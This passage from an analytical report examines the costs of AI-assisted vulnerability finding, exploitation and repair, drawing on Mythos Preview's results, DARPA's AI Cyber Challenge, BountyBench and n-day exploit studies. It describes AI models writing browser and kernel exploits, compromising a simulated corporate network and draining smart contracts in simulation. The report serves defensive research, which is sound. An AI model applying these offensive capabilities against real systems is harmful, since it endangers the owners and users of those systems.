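Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, but still considers AI tools in general far better than older code analyzers. Such tools had already led to 200 or 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Mythos could therefore find only the flaws that remained.

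Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) went further and inferred that the earlier tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. That may be true of Mythos, but curl still had many flaws. Two weeks later, its June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) One scan with a powerful model had missed most of the flaws that people using other tools found within weeks.

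### Better at finding, or better funded?

Epoch AI found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws with Mythos Preview, but was unsure whether the ability to find them had also jumped. High- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 2,500 for July, five times the monthly record before Mythos. But spending also rose. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free model use to the organizations in its program, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

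According to Epoch AI, AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability research, reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognizing a flaw is much easier than finding it. Pesoli and colleagues object that someone who points a model at the right part of a program has already done much of the search. In the OpenBSD campaign, giving a model only the file with the 27-year-old flaw would have made nearly all of the other runs unnecessary. The model might also have raised many false alarms if asked about thousands of harmless files, which a test on known flaws does not measure. Pesoli and colleagues propose measuring how much time and money an unguided system needs to produce its first useful finding.

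One of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to a fair comparison because each model had the same number of runs. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while the new model, Mythos Preview, caused 595, roughly twice as many. The cost of a run may differ between models, so this is still not a comparison per dollar.

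Epoch AI suspects that the practical gain lies mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Anthropic's data support this. Its contractors checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The results for curl later in the year were less favorable. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities sent on November 5 by a free scanning service run by Anthropic. The curl team accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Thus 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but the service labeled far too many of these problems as vulnerabilities. The acceptance rate is also somewhat lower because the team had become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability.

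### The kinds of flaw that models find

Vulnerabilities found by AI are generally less likely to be low-severity than others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing which types of vulnerabilities people discover, as well as how quickly they discover them. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 50% of the vulnerabilities Google identified as probably found by AI allowed an attacker to run their own programs on the target machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low-risk, compared with 69% of the rest.

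According to Google, much of the difference arises because researchers tend to point AI agents at critical infrastructure and sensitive security boundaries, where any flaw is likely to be serious. The figures therefore don't show that spending a dollar on model time finds more serious flaws than spending it on other methods. Google's sample is also incomplete, because the public catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without listing them.

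The number of vulnerabilities published each month doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of those published in 2026. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports a higher rate from other research, 1.3% for AI-discovered flaws, which was no different from the rate for other flaws.

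An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups followed within a week. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google regards such cases as an early indicator, not yet a trend. They show that a defender's spending on discovery can save attackers the cost of a search if the flaw is published before most users have installed the fix.

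### How fast the price is falling

The steepest reported fall in cost comes from Xint, which sells AI security testing. *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. According to Xint, models still could not find the flaw in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July. In September, a model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

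The tenfold fall in two months is striking, but it was measured on one flaw that Xint had chosen in advance. The $350 produced no finding, so it isn't the price of finding a flaw either. The $4.24, like the $50 in the OpenBSD campaign, is the cost of a successful search alone. If the September model succeeded only once in five attempts at that cost, the expected cost of finding the flaw would be about $21.

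Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of generating candidate reports by pricing the text that a model reads and writes in an average run, multiplying by the number of runs, and adding the cost of the machines and other tools. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $25 per million written, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5. A run that reads two million tokens and writes 400,000 would therefore cost $20 with Opus and $4 with Haiku. But if Haiku were only a tenth as likely as Opus to find the flaw in each run, the expected cost of finding it would be twice as high with Haiku. A model with higher token prices can therefore be the cheaper one to search with.

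If checking a report costs a defender at least $50, the fall from $43 to $4.24 in Xint's test lowers the combined cost of finding and checking by less than half.

Stenberg, who doesn't sell scanning tools, has posted about the number of flaws found in curl, though not the dollar cost of finding them. His posts don't show a simple decline in the flaws left to find. In late August 2026, he wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, claims that AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities within days. This is a vendor's account of beating its rivals, but there were clearly more flaws to find. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 fixes for the October release, which the team had brought forward because one of the flaws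 was rather significant.

### Whether each new model restarts the curve

With fuzzing, each additional flaw takes exponentially more machine time. An invented example shows how a better model would change a similar cost curve. Suppose a program has four flaws, a new model is ten times as likely as the old one to find each flaw, and the owner pays for 1,000 runs at $20 each.

| Flaw | Old model's chance per run | Found in 1,000 runs of the old model | Found in 1,000 runs of the new model |
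|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | almost certainly | almost certainly |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost certainly |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| D | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% |

The new model finds about one more flaw for the same $20,000. The next flaw is then as hard for it to find as the previous one was for the old model. A uniform improvement therefore has the same effect as a larger budget, and returns still diminish. The curve of diminishing returns starts over only if the new model can easily find flaws that were practically impossible for the old one to find, as the FFmpeg flaw was for fuzzers.

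The jump in Firefox from 14 high-severity bugs to 180 has a simpler explanation than such a restart, which is that the search had probably not yet reached diminishing returns. The first campaign lasted only two weeks, and Mozilla reports that even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of new vulnerabilities once it ran in Mozilla's own pipeline. Mozilla also says that it has not found all the remaining bugs.

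curl is a better test, because so many tools had already searched it. Stenberg wrote in May that finding new bugs was slowly getting harder, and most of the later ones were minor. Yet the project had published 188 vulnerabilities in its entire history up to that month, and by November it had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone. Some of these may be in new code, since the developers fix about 200 bugs a month and any change can introduce a flaw. The 25-year-old bug was not new, however, and many earlier searches had missed it. The most likely reading is that returns diminish for each combination of model and method, while a different combination makes some of the remaining flaws cheap again.

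Even after a clean scan, the next capable tool may find flaws that the earlier one missed. Repeating the search costs a defender less because the pipeline is already built, and Mozilla calls swapping in a new model trivial. Stenberg wants to keep scanning curl until the tools stop finding problems. The November scan ran on Anthropic's machines at no charge to the project, but curl's maintainers then spent days assessing the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

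## Automated competitions and paired tests of attack and repair

In the searches of Firefox and curl, models looked for flaws, while people judged the results and handled the fixes. In an automated competition, software does all three tasks on a fixed budget. Because the organizers plant many of the flaws, they can count how many of those the software misses. Other tests have the same model attempt both an attack and a repair, which allows a more direct comparison of attack and defense.

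### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first hacking tournament for machines. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes seven systems competing for almost ten hours on software written for the event. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the systems earned points for protecting their machines, finding flaws and keeping the software working.

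The organizers also gave each team's fixes to its opponents, who could copy them or look for a way around them. Brumley (2018), who led the team behind the winning system, Mayhem, recalls in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that this went on for more than 95 rounds. If a fix added more than 5% overhead to a program, Mayhem might do better to leave the flaw in place unless someone seemed to be attacking it. In a separate study, Mayhem spent about five minutes on each of 37,391 Linux programs and found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each and 250 working exploits at $21 each.

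### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next competition of this kind allowed language models and used real open-source software, including curl and Wireshark. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the August 2025 final using the organizers' database and the teams' code. Co-author Taesoo Kim helped build the winning system.

Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the software, most of them written by hand so that a model could not reproduce the fix from its training data. A system had 12 hours to search a whole program, or six hours to search a recent change to one.

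| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Proof, an input that triggers the flaw | 2 |
| Fix that stops the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 |
| Correct verdict on another tool's candidate report | 1 |
| Bundle that correctly links the items above for one flaw | 7 |

Proofs, fixes and verdicts lost value over time, down to half at the deadline, and an incorrect bundle cost points. The organizers also multiplied each challenge score by

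$$M = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of accurate submissions. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. Few maintainers would be so forgiving if half the reports they received were wrong. Even so, the penalty cost the company Theori second place. Only 44% of its submissions were correct, so it lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 behind another company, Trail of Bits.

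Team Atlanta won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, largely because its system kept running. The second- and third-placed systems both stopped working partway through the week. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a system that used only basic techniques, but used them reliably, would have ranked in the top three.

### Why some sources say 77% and others 86%

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results as 86% and 68%. The slides from the award ceremony, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, give 77% and 61%. The difference is in the denominator. The organizers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63, as both DARPA and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* explain in editor's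 notes. (ARPA-H, a health research agency, helped run the competition.)

The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA also describes it as a share of the flaws the teams identified. The teams fixed 80% of the flaws they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and fixed 25%. The average time to produce a fix fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

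The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with fixes for 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25, with fixes for 12.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA compares the average cost of a competition task, about $152, with the bug bounties that software owners pay to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. These bounties range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But Carney's slides define the $152 as the average cost per successful task of any kind, including a correct verdict on someone else's report, for which no owner would pay a bounty.

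The teams spent about $359,000 in total. If DARPA calculated its average cost by dividing this total by the number of successes, it counted about 2,360 successes. Even if every team had proved, fixed and bundled every known flaw once and judged every report correctly, there would have been fewer than 2,000, so the count probably includes repeated proofs of the same flaw. One system, Lacrosse, generated over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

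| $359,000 divided by | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks of any kind | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Distinct planted flaws found | 54 | $6,650 |
| Distinct planted flaws fixed | 43 | $8,350 |

The last two figures are too high for someone who runs just one system, because seven teams were searching the same programs. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, using 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credits. It submitted 34 correct bundles containing both a proof and a fix, or about $3,000 per bundle. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems.

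Models accounted for $82,000 of the total and cloud computing for the rest, so cheaper models alone would have cut the bill by less than a quarter.

### What plain fuzzing could find

To judge how difficult the planted flaws were, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer three times for up to six hours, using 16 processor cores per harness. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The runs took 8,906 core-hours, which would cost about $445, or $13 per flaw found, at the five cents per core-hour assumed above for the Ubuntu campaign.

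The price is so low partly because the researchers knew where to look. They fuzzed only harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and stopped once they had found all the flaws they expected. The competing systems had to divide their effort among as many as 55 harnesses in one project, without knowing whether the project contained a planted flaw.

The systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not. Some of these required a valid PDF file or spreadsheet, and others required text that would still trigger the flaw after the program had decoded it. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of this gain to language models, which can work out such formats from the code. One team used little besides models and plain fuzzing and still found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had been told which recent change to search, which is easier than searching a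 whole program.

These counts imply that all seven systems missed two flaws that plain fuzzing could find, and that neither the systems nor plain fuzzing found seven others. Practical problems caused many of the failures on easy flaws. Wireshark, for example, has 4.9 million lines of code, and building it could fill a system's disks or exhaust its memory.

### Fixes that pass the tests and are still wrong

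A fix is harder to check than a crash because it must remove the cause of the crash without changing anything else.

Zhang, Park and colleagues tested two basic repair tools on the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a small repair program from Team Atlanta's system. Both used a model from February 2025 and received an input that triggered each flaw. Automatic checks rebuilt the program, tried the input again and ran the project's tests. Two reviewers then examined the fixes that passed.

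| Tool | Flaws with a fix that passed | Wrong on human review | Correctly fixed | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 | $120 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 | $222 |

One fix stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colors at the edges. In several programs with infinite loops, the tools merely limited the number of repetitions.

Generating all these fixes cost about $341 in model use, and checking them took two person-weeks. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for checking reports, those 80 hours of review would cost $8,000 to $20,000. Each correct fix therefore cost about $5 to generate, or between $130 and $320 including review.

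Among the competing systems, about 84% of Team Atlanta's fixes and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct, compared with 32% of Theori's. The organizers tested each fix against the proofs from every team, which is stricter than using a single input. Such tests can still miss changes in a program's behavior, so some of the 43 credited fixes may be wrong too.

Newer models still have this problem. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes packed a command's arguments incorrectly, which caused a crash when the program ran. The developers corrected the compiler, whereas an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped that crash but left similar commands vulnerable.

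Shen and colleagues' benchmark contains 213 flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. Because agents may remember published fixes, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' fixes were very similar to the developers' fixes. A fix counted as correct only if it stopped other inputs that triggered the same flaw, passed the project's tests, and, on harmless inputs, gave the same output as a fix the researchers had checked by hand.

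The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of cases, but only 57% to 59% of their fixes passed all the checks. Codex, OpenAI's general coding assistant, did best, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Team Atlanta's system, which won the competition, reached 48%, although it ran on the newest models and had a budget of up to $20 per flaw instead of $5.

The 11 agents' attempts cost about $6,500 in total, or roughly $6 per correct fix. Raising the spending limit fivefold helped very little, and no agent could fix 67 of the flaws. The benchmark deliberately uses hard cases, so agents should do better on ordinary flaws. But if an owner tested Codex's fixes only against the original crash, about four in ten of the fixes they accepted would fail the fuller checks.

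### BountyBench

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, measured finding, exploiting and fixing on the same software. They set up 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which the owners had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each agent had up to three attempts at each of these tasks:

- **Detect:** find an unspecified flaw and write an exploit that works on the current version but fails once that flaw is fixed.
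- **Exploit:** carry out a particular attack, given a description of the flaw.
- **Patch:** change the code so that a prepared exploit fails and the software still works, given the same kind of description.

In one system, a customer could delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned it. A successful fix added one condition to the command that deletes projects.

The table shows three of the eight agents. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the total cost of model use divided by the number of successes.

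| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3-high | 12.5%, $25 | 47.5%, $1.80 | 90%, $1.25 |
| Claude Code | 5%, $93 | 57.5%, $1.75 | 87.5%, $2.35 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5%, $102 | 67.5%, $2.35 | 60%, $2.75 |

For these agents, finding a flaw cost 14 to 53 times as much as exploiting a known one, so attackers who use known flaws (n-days) avoid most of the model cost.

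The balance between exploiting and fixing depended heavily on the tools around the model. Claude Code and the custom agent both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude Code fixed more flaws and exploited fewer. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that coding assistants do better at repair because they have tools for editing files. Safety refusals may also have lowered some scores, since the Codex agents refused in 11% to 14% of cases.

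Together, the eight agents fixed flaws worth $69,508 in bounties and found flaws worth $9,700, though these totals can count the same bounty up to eight times. The best agent at repair fixed flaws worth $14,422 using $21 of model time, and the best at detection found flaws worth $3,720 using $123. There is no matching figure for attacks because the harm an exploit could do is much harder to price.

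Each fix only had to stop one exploit and pass the available tests. The 90% figure is probably too high, given the later results on wrong fixes.

### A contest that ended near parity

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, let agents attack and defend at the same time. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes. The results for the 46 team entries were:

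- The attacking agent broke into the opponent's machine in 28.3%.
- The defending agent fixed at least one flaw in 54.3%.
- It fixed a flaw and kept all services available in 23.9%.
- It did both of these and kept the opponent out in 15.2%.

The defenders' lead is statistically significant only if any fix counts as success. It disappears if a fix must also keep the services available, because the agents often broke something while repairing the machine, for example by changing unrelated login settings.

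When only fixes that kept services available counted as successful defenses, the attackers' success rate was 4 percentage points higher than the defenders', with a 95% interval from 14 points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near parity, but the sample is too small to rule out a considerable advantage for either side. Conditions were also unequal, since defenders had the administrator password for their machine, while attackers had only a network address and little time for an attack with several steps. People sometimes had to redirect the agents.

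### Results with newer models

In a February 2026 test, AI agents scored higher on attack than on repair. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark built on serious flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The best model exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The highest score for finding flaws was 45.6%. The exploiting and fixing scores come from smaller sets of flaws than the finding score, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the benchmark's supposedly severe flaws could not be exploited in practice.

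*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared attack and repair on 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the flaw's visible effects, and a repair succeeded if it stopped them.

| Model | Flaws attacked successfully | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

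GPT-5.3-Codex seems to favor defenders because it scores higher at repair than at attack, though the difference is not statistically conclusive. A defender would still repair slightly more flaws with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.3-Codex looks more defensive only because it is much worse at attack, so the gap between a model's two scores can be misleading.

Heldt and colleagues also built five test environments without published solutions, some based on real, still unfixed flaws that they had reported privately. Average scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.07 higher for repair over 15 comparisons, but it scored higher for attack when one environment was left out. Attack and repair scores give partial credit under different rules, so they don't show how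 much more likely one side is to succeed.

After a repair had stopped the first exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), some of which involved unfinished repairs. In a separate series of 117 rounds, the defending agent changed the code and the attacking agent could read the change before responding. The attacker won 115 rounds (98%), but the share of fixes it got around may be lower, because it also won whenever a change broke the program and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail. Letting attackers read the fixes is realistic for open-source software, where anyone can do so.

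### What a contest leaves out

The AI Cyber Challenge had no attackers, and the proofs that teams submitted only had to trigger a flaw, usually by crashing the program. The results therefore cannot show how much the same systems would save an intruder who needs a reliable exploit.

The organizers also did some of the defenders' work in advance by supplying every scored project with build instructions and at least one working harness. A shortage of this kind of preparation had limited the fuzzing of GStreamer. The budgets were hundreds of dollars per challenge, which would be a lot for a volunteer project. But the teams have published their systems, and others have since run them with cheaper models.

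In the competition, a fix earned points as soon as it passed the organizers' tests. DARPA's average of 45 minutes therefore leaves out the time it takes to persuade a maintainer to accept the change, to release a new version and to get users to install it.

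## After a flaw is found: exploiting, fixing and installing

Once a flaw is known, an attacker has to turn it into a reliable exploit, while the defender has to get a fix onto every affected machine.

### Why a crash is not yet an exploit

A memory error typically crashes a program because the program overwrites data it shouldn't. To gain more than a crash, an attacker has to control what the program overwrites and what it writes there. Operating systems and browsers make this difficult by putting a program's data at random addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where it is. They also run risky components in a sandbox. An attacker who wants to control a computer through a web page may therefore need one flaw to reveal addresses, another to take over the process displaying the page, and a third to escape the sandbox.

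Pesoli and colleagues distinguish several products on the way from a crash to a working attack. A crash may give the attacker a primitive, a limited power such as reading a chosen piece of memory. Several primitives may combine into an exploit that works in a test set-up, and that exploit may become part of a chain that works against a well-protected target. Any of these steps can fail, which helps explain why high-end exploits stayed expensive after fuzzing had made crashes easy to find.

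Until recently, language models were poor at the steps that follow finding a flaw. In early 2026, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on model use to get two crude Firefox exploits, which worked only in a test setting with protections removed. The figure of roughly $2,000 per exploit therefore excludes the cost of getting past those protections.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mythos Preview did on two harder benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, is by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, who led the team behind Mayhem. It gives a model 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with their fixes, and automatically checks how far the model gets. To reach the highest level, the model must be able to run any code the attacker chooses in the whole V8 process, which in a browser amounts to taking over a tab.

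All the models could trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview reached the highest level for 21 of the 41, with six attempts at each. No other model reached that level with the benchmark's standard tools, though one did for two flaws with a proprietary set of tools. For one flaw, publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time, which matters to an attacker who may get only one attempt.

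The other benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and projects from OSS-Fuzz. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit, with some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%) and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (under 2%). In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview exploited a different flaw from the one it was assigned, which would still be useful to a real attacker.

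Attackers face fewer of these obstacles with smart contracts, because an exploit pays out directly. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited since January 2026. Given eight attempts at each contract in simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

### A published fix shows where the flaw was

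Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. This used to require scarce specialists, who often needed weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry worm began spreading through Windows computers 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws with published fixes took a month or more to exploit.

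*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reported how quickly Anthropic's models could do the same work. The tests used 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For Windows, the models received no source code, only the compiled program before and after the fix, a comparison of the changed functions, and Microsoft's short public description of the flaw. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

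| Model | Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview first crashed Windows after 31 minutes and triggered all 18 flaws within six hours. Triggering them cost about $2,200, or $120 per flaw. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, so gaining full control of the machine cost about 16 times as much as crashing it. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour.

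Xiao and colleagues overstate their results somewhat when they conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month's worth of fixes into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and the reported times are for the fastest of three attempts, assuming all the attempts run at once. The Windows exploits help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. The Firefox exploits attacked the JavaScript engine outside the browser and its sandbox. An attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

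Eight exploits are still enough for an attacker who needs only one. The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which fixes can wait, because those ratings estimate what human specialists would manage. Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely.

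With Firefox, attackers can also study a fix before ordinary users can install it, because Mozilla's developers add the fix to the public source code before they release the version that contains it. For the flaws in the test, the median delay was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

Other projects leave such gaps open for longer. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers made in the main copy of their code but not in a version that people actually use. Finding these omissions used to be very hard and is now very easy.

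### Attacks that take many steps

Taking over one machine is only part of an intrusion into a company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over fully, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so it would probably have got further with a higher one.

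Small obstacles at each step can greatly reduce an intruder's chance of completing all 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and failures were independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean about a 96% chance of succeeding at each step. If defenders had an additional 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, the chance of finishing would fall from 30% to about 6%. Gaynor's argument that an intruder in a well-watched network has to be perfect rests on this compounding of risk.

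AISI's network had no such defenders. It lacked the usual monitoring tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. In another simulation, modeled on an industrial plant, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial controls.

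### From a confirmed flaw to an installed fix

The defender's costs continue after the finding too. Pesoli and colleagues add the cost of preparing fixes, $C_R$, and of reviewing and shipping them, $C_T$, to their formula for the cost of a validated finding:

$$C_{accepted} = C_{finding} + \frac{C_R + C_T}{N_s}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of validated findings.

The invented company in the first section paid $5,000 for model use and $15,000 for checking, and got 20 validated findings. Suppose each fix takes four hours to prepare and another four to review and release, at $150 an hour. This adds $24,000, so each released fix costs $2,200. If a model prepared the fixes for free, the cost would fall to $1,600. If the search were also free, each fix would still cost $1,350, all of it for people's time.

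AI makes a flaw quicker to confirm when it supplies an input that triggers it, and it can draft a fix for a few dollars. But many automatic fixes pass the tests and are still wrong, so someone who knows the program has to read them. Release schedules cause further delay. Microsoft, for example, publishes most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, with exceptions for the most urgent.

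The owners of the affected systems then have to install the fix. IT teams often have to test it first in case it crashes their systems, and many fixes require downtime (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*). Even Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Schneier suggests in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that AI could test updates in a simulated copy of an organization's systems, which would make it safer to install them quickly.

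Better testing won't help devices that nobody updates. Schneier's examples include internet-connected refrigerators, security cameras and industrial equipment, much of which has no security team and some of which cannot be updated. Xiao and colleagues add medical devices, and note that such equipment often has fixed maintenance windows, uptime guarantees or built-in software that only the vendor can change.

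Installation work, unlike review work, need not double when the number of discoveries doubles, because an organization installs an update once regardless of how many fixes it contains. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, mentions recent updates with up to 1,000 fixes. Wilson complains that defenders can't judge an update's urgency from such a number, because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others.

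### The load on maintainers

Every finding in open-source software goes to a maintainer, who is often a volunteer. Under Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of its findings. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, the ledger listed 37,966 findings in early November. Only 217 were labeled "fixed", while 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

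These numbers indicate a backlog but not its cause. Only 7,349 of the findings were public. A missing fix may mean that the maintainer is overworked, that nobody has sent the report yet, or that the ledger is out of date. The ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's account with Anthropic's figures and concluded that part of the criticism is based on a misreading of those figures.

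VulnCheck's other complaint, that Anthropic's free scanning service leaves validation to maintainers, is better founded. The curl team was left to validate the 45 reports it received in November.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the curl project had already changed its procedure by then. Since October 26, the project has accepted private reports only for flaws of high or critical severity. People report less severe flaws in public on GitHub, where more volunteers can help assess and fix them. These flaws accounted for over 90% of reports in recent years. Attackers can now read about them before a fix exists, but most of these flaws don't justify the extra work of handling them in secret.

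Defenders also have to check whether published exploit code is real. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI are now common for prominent flaws, and VulnCheck most often rejects GitHub entries because they contain no exploit code. Attackers looking for ready-made tools also have to sort through these fake and empty entries.

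### Twice as many published vulnerabilities

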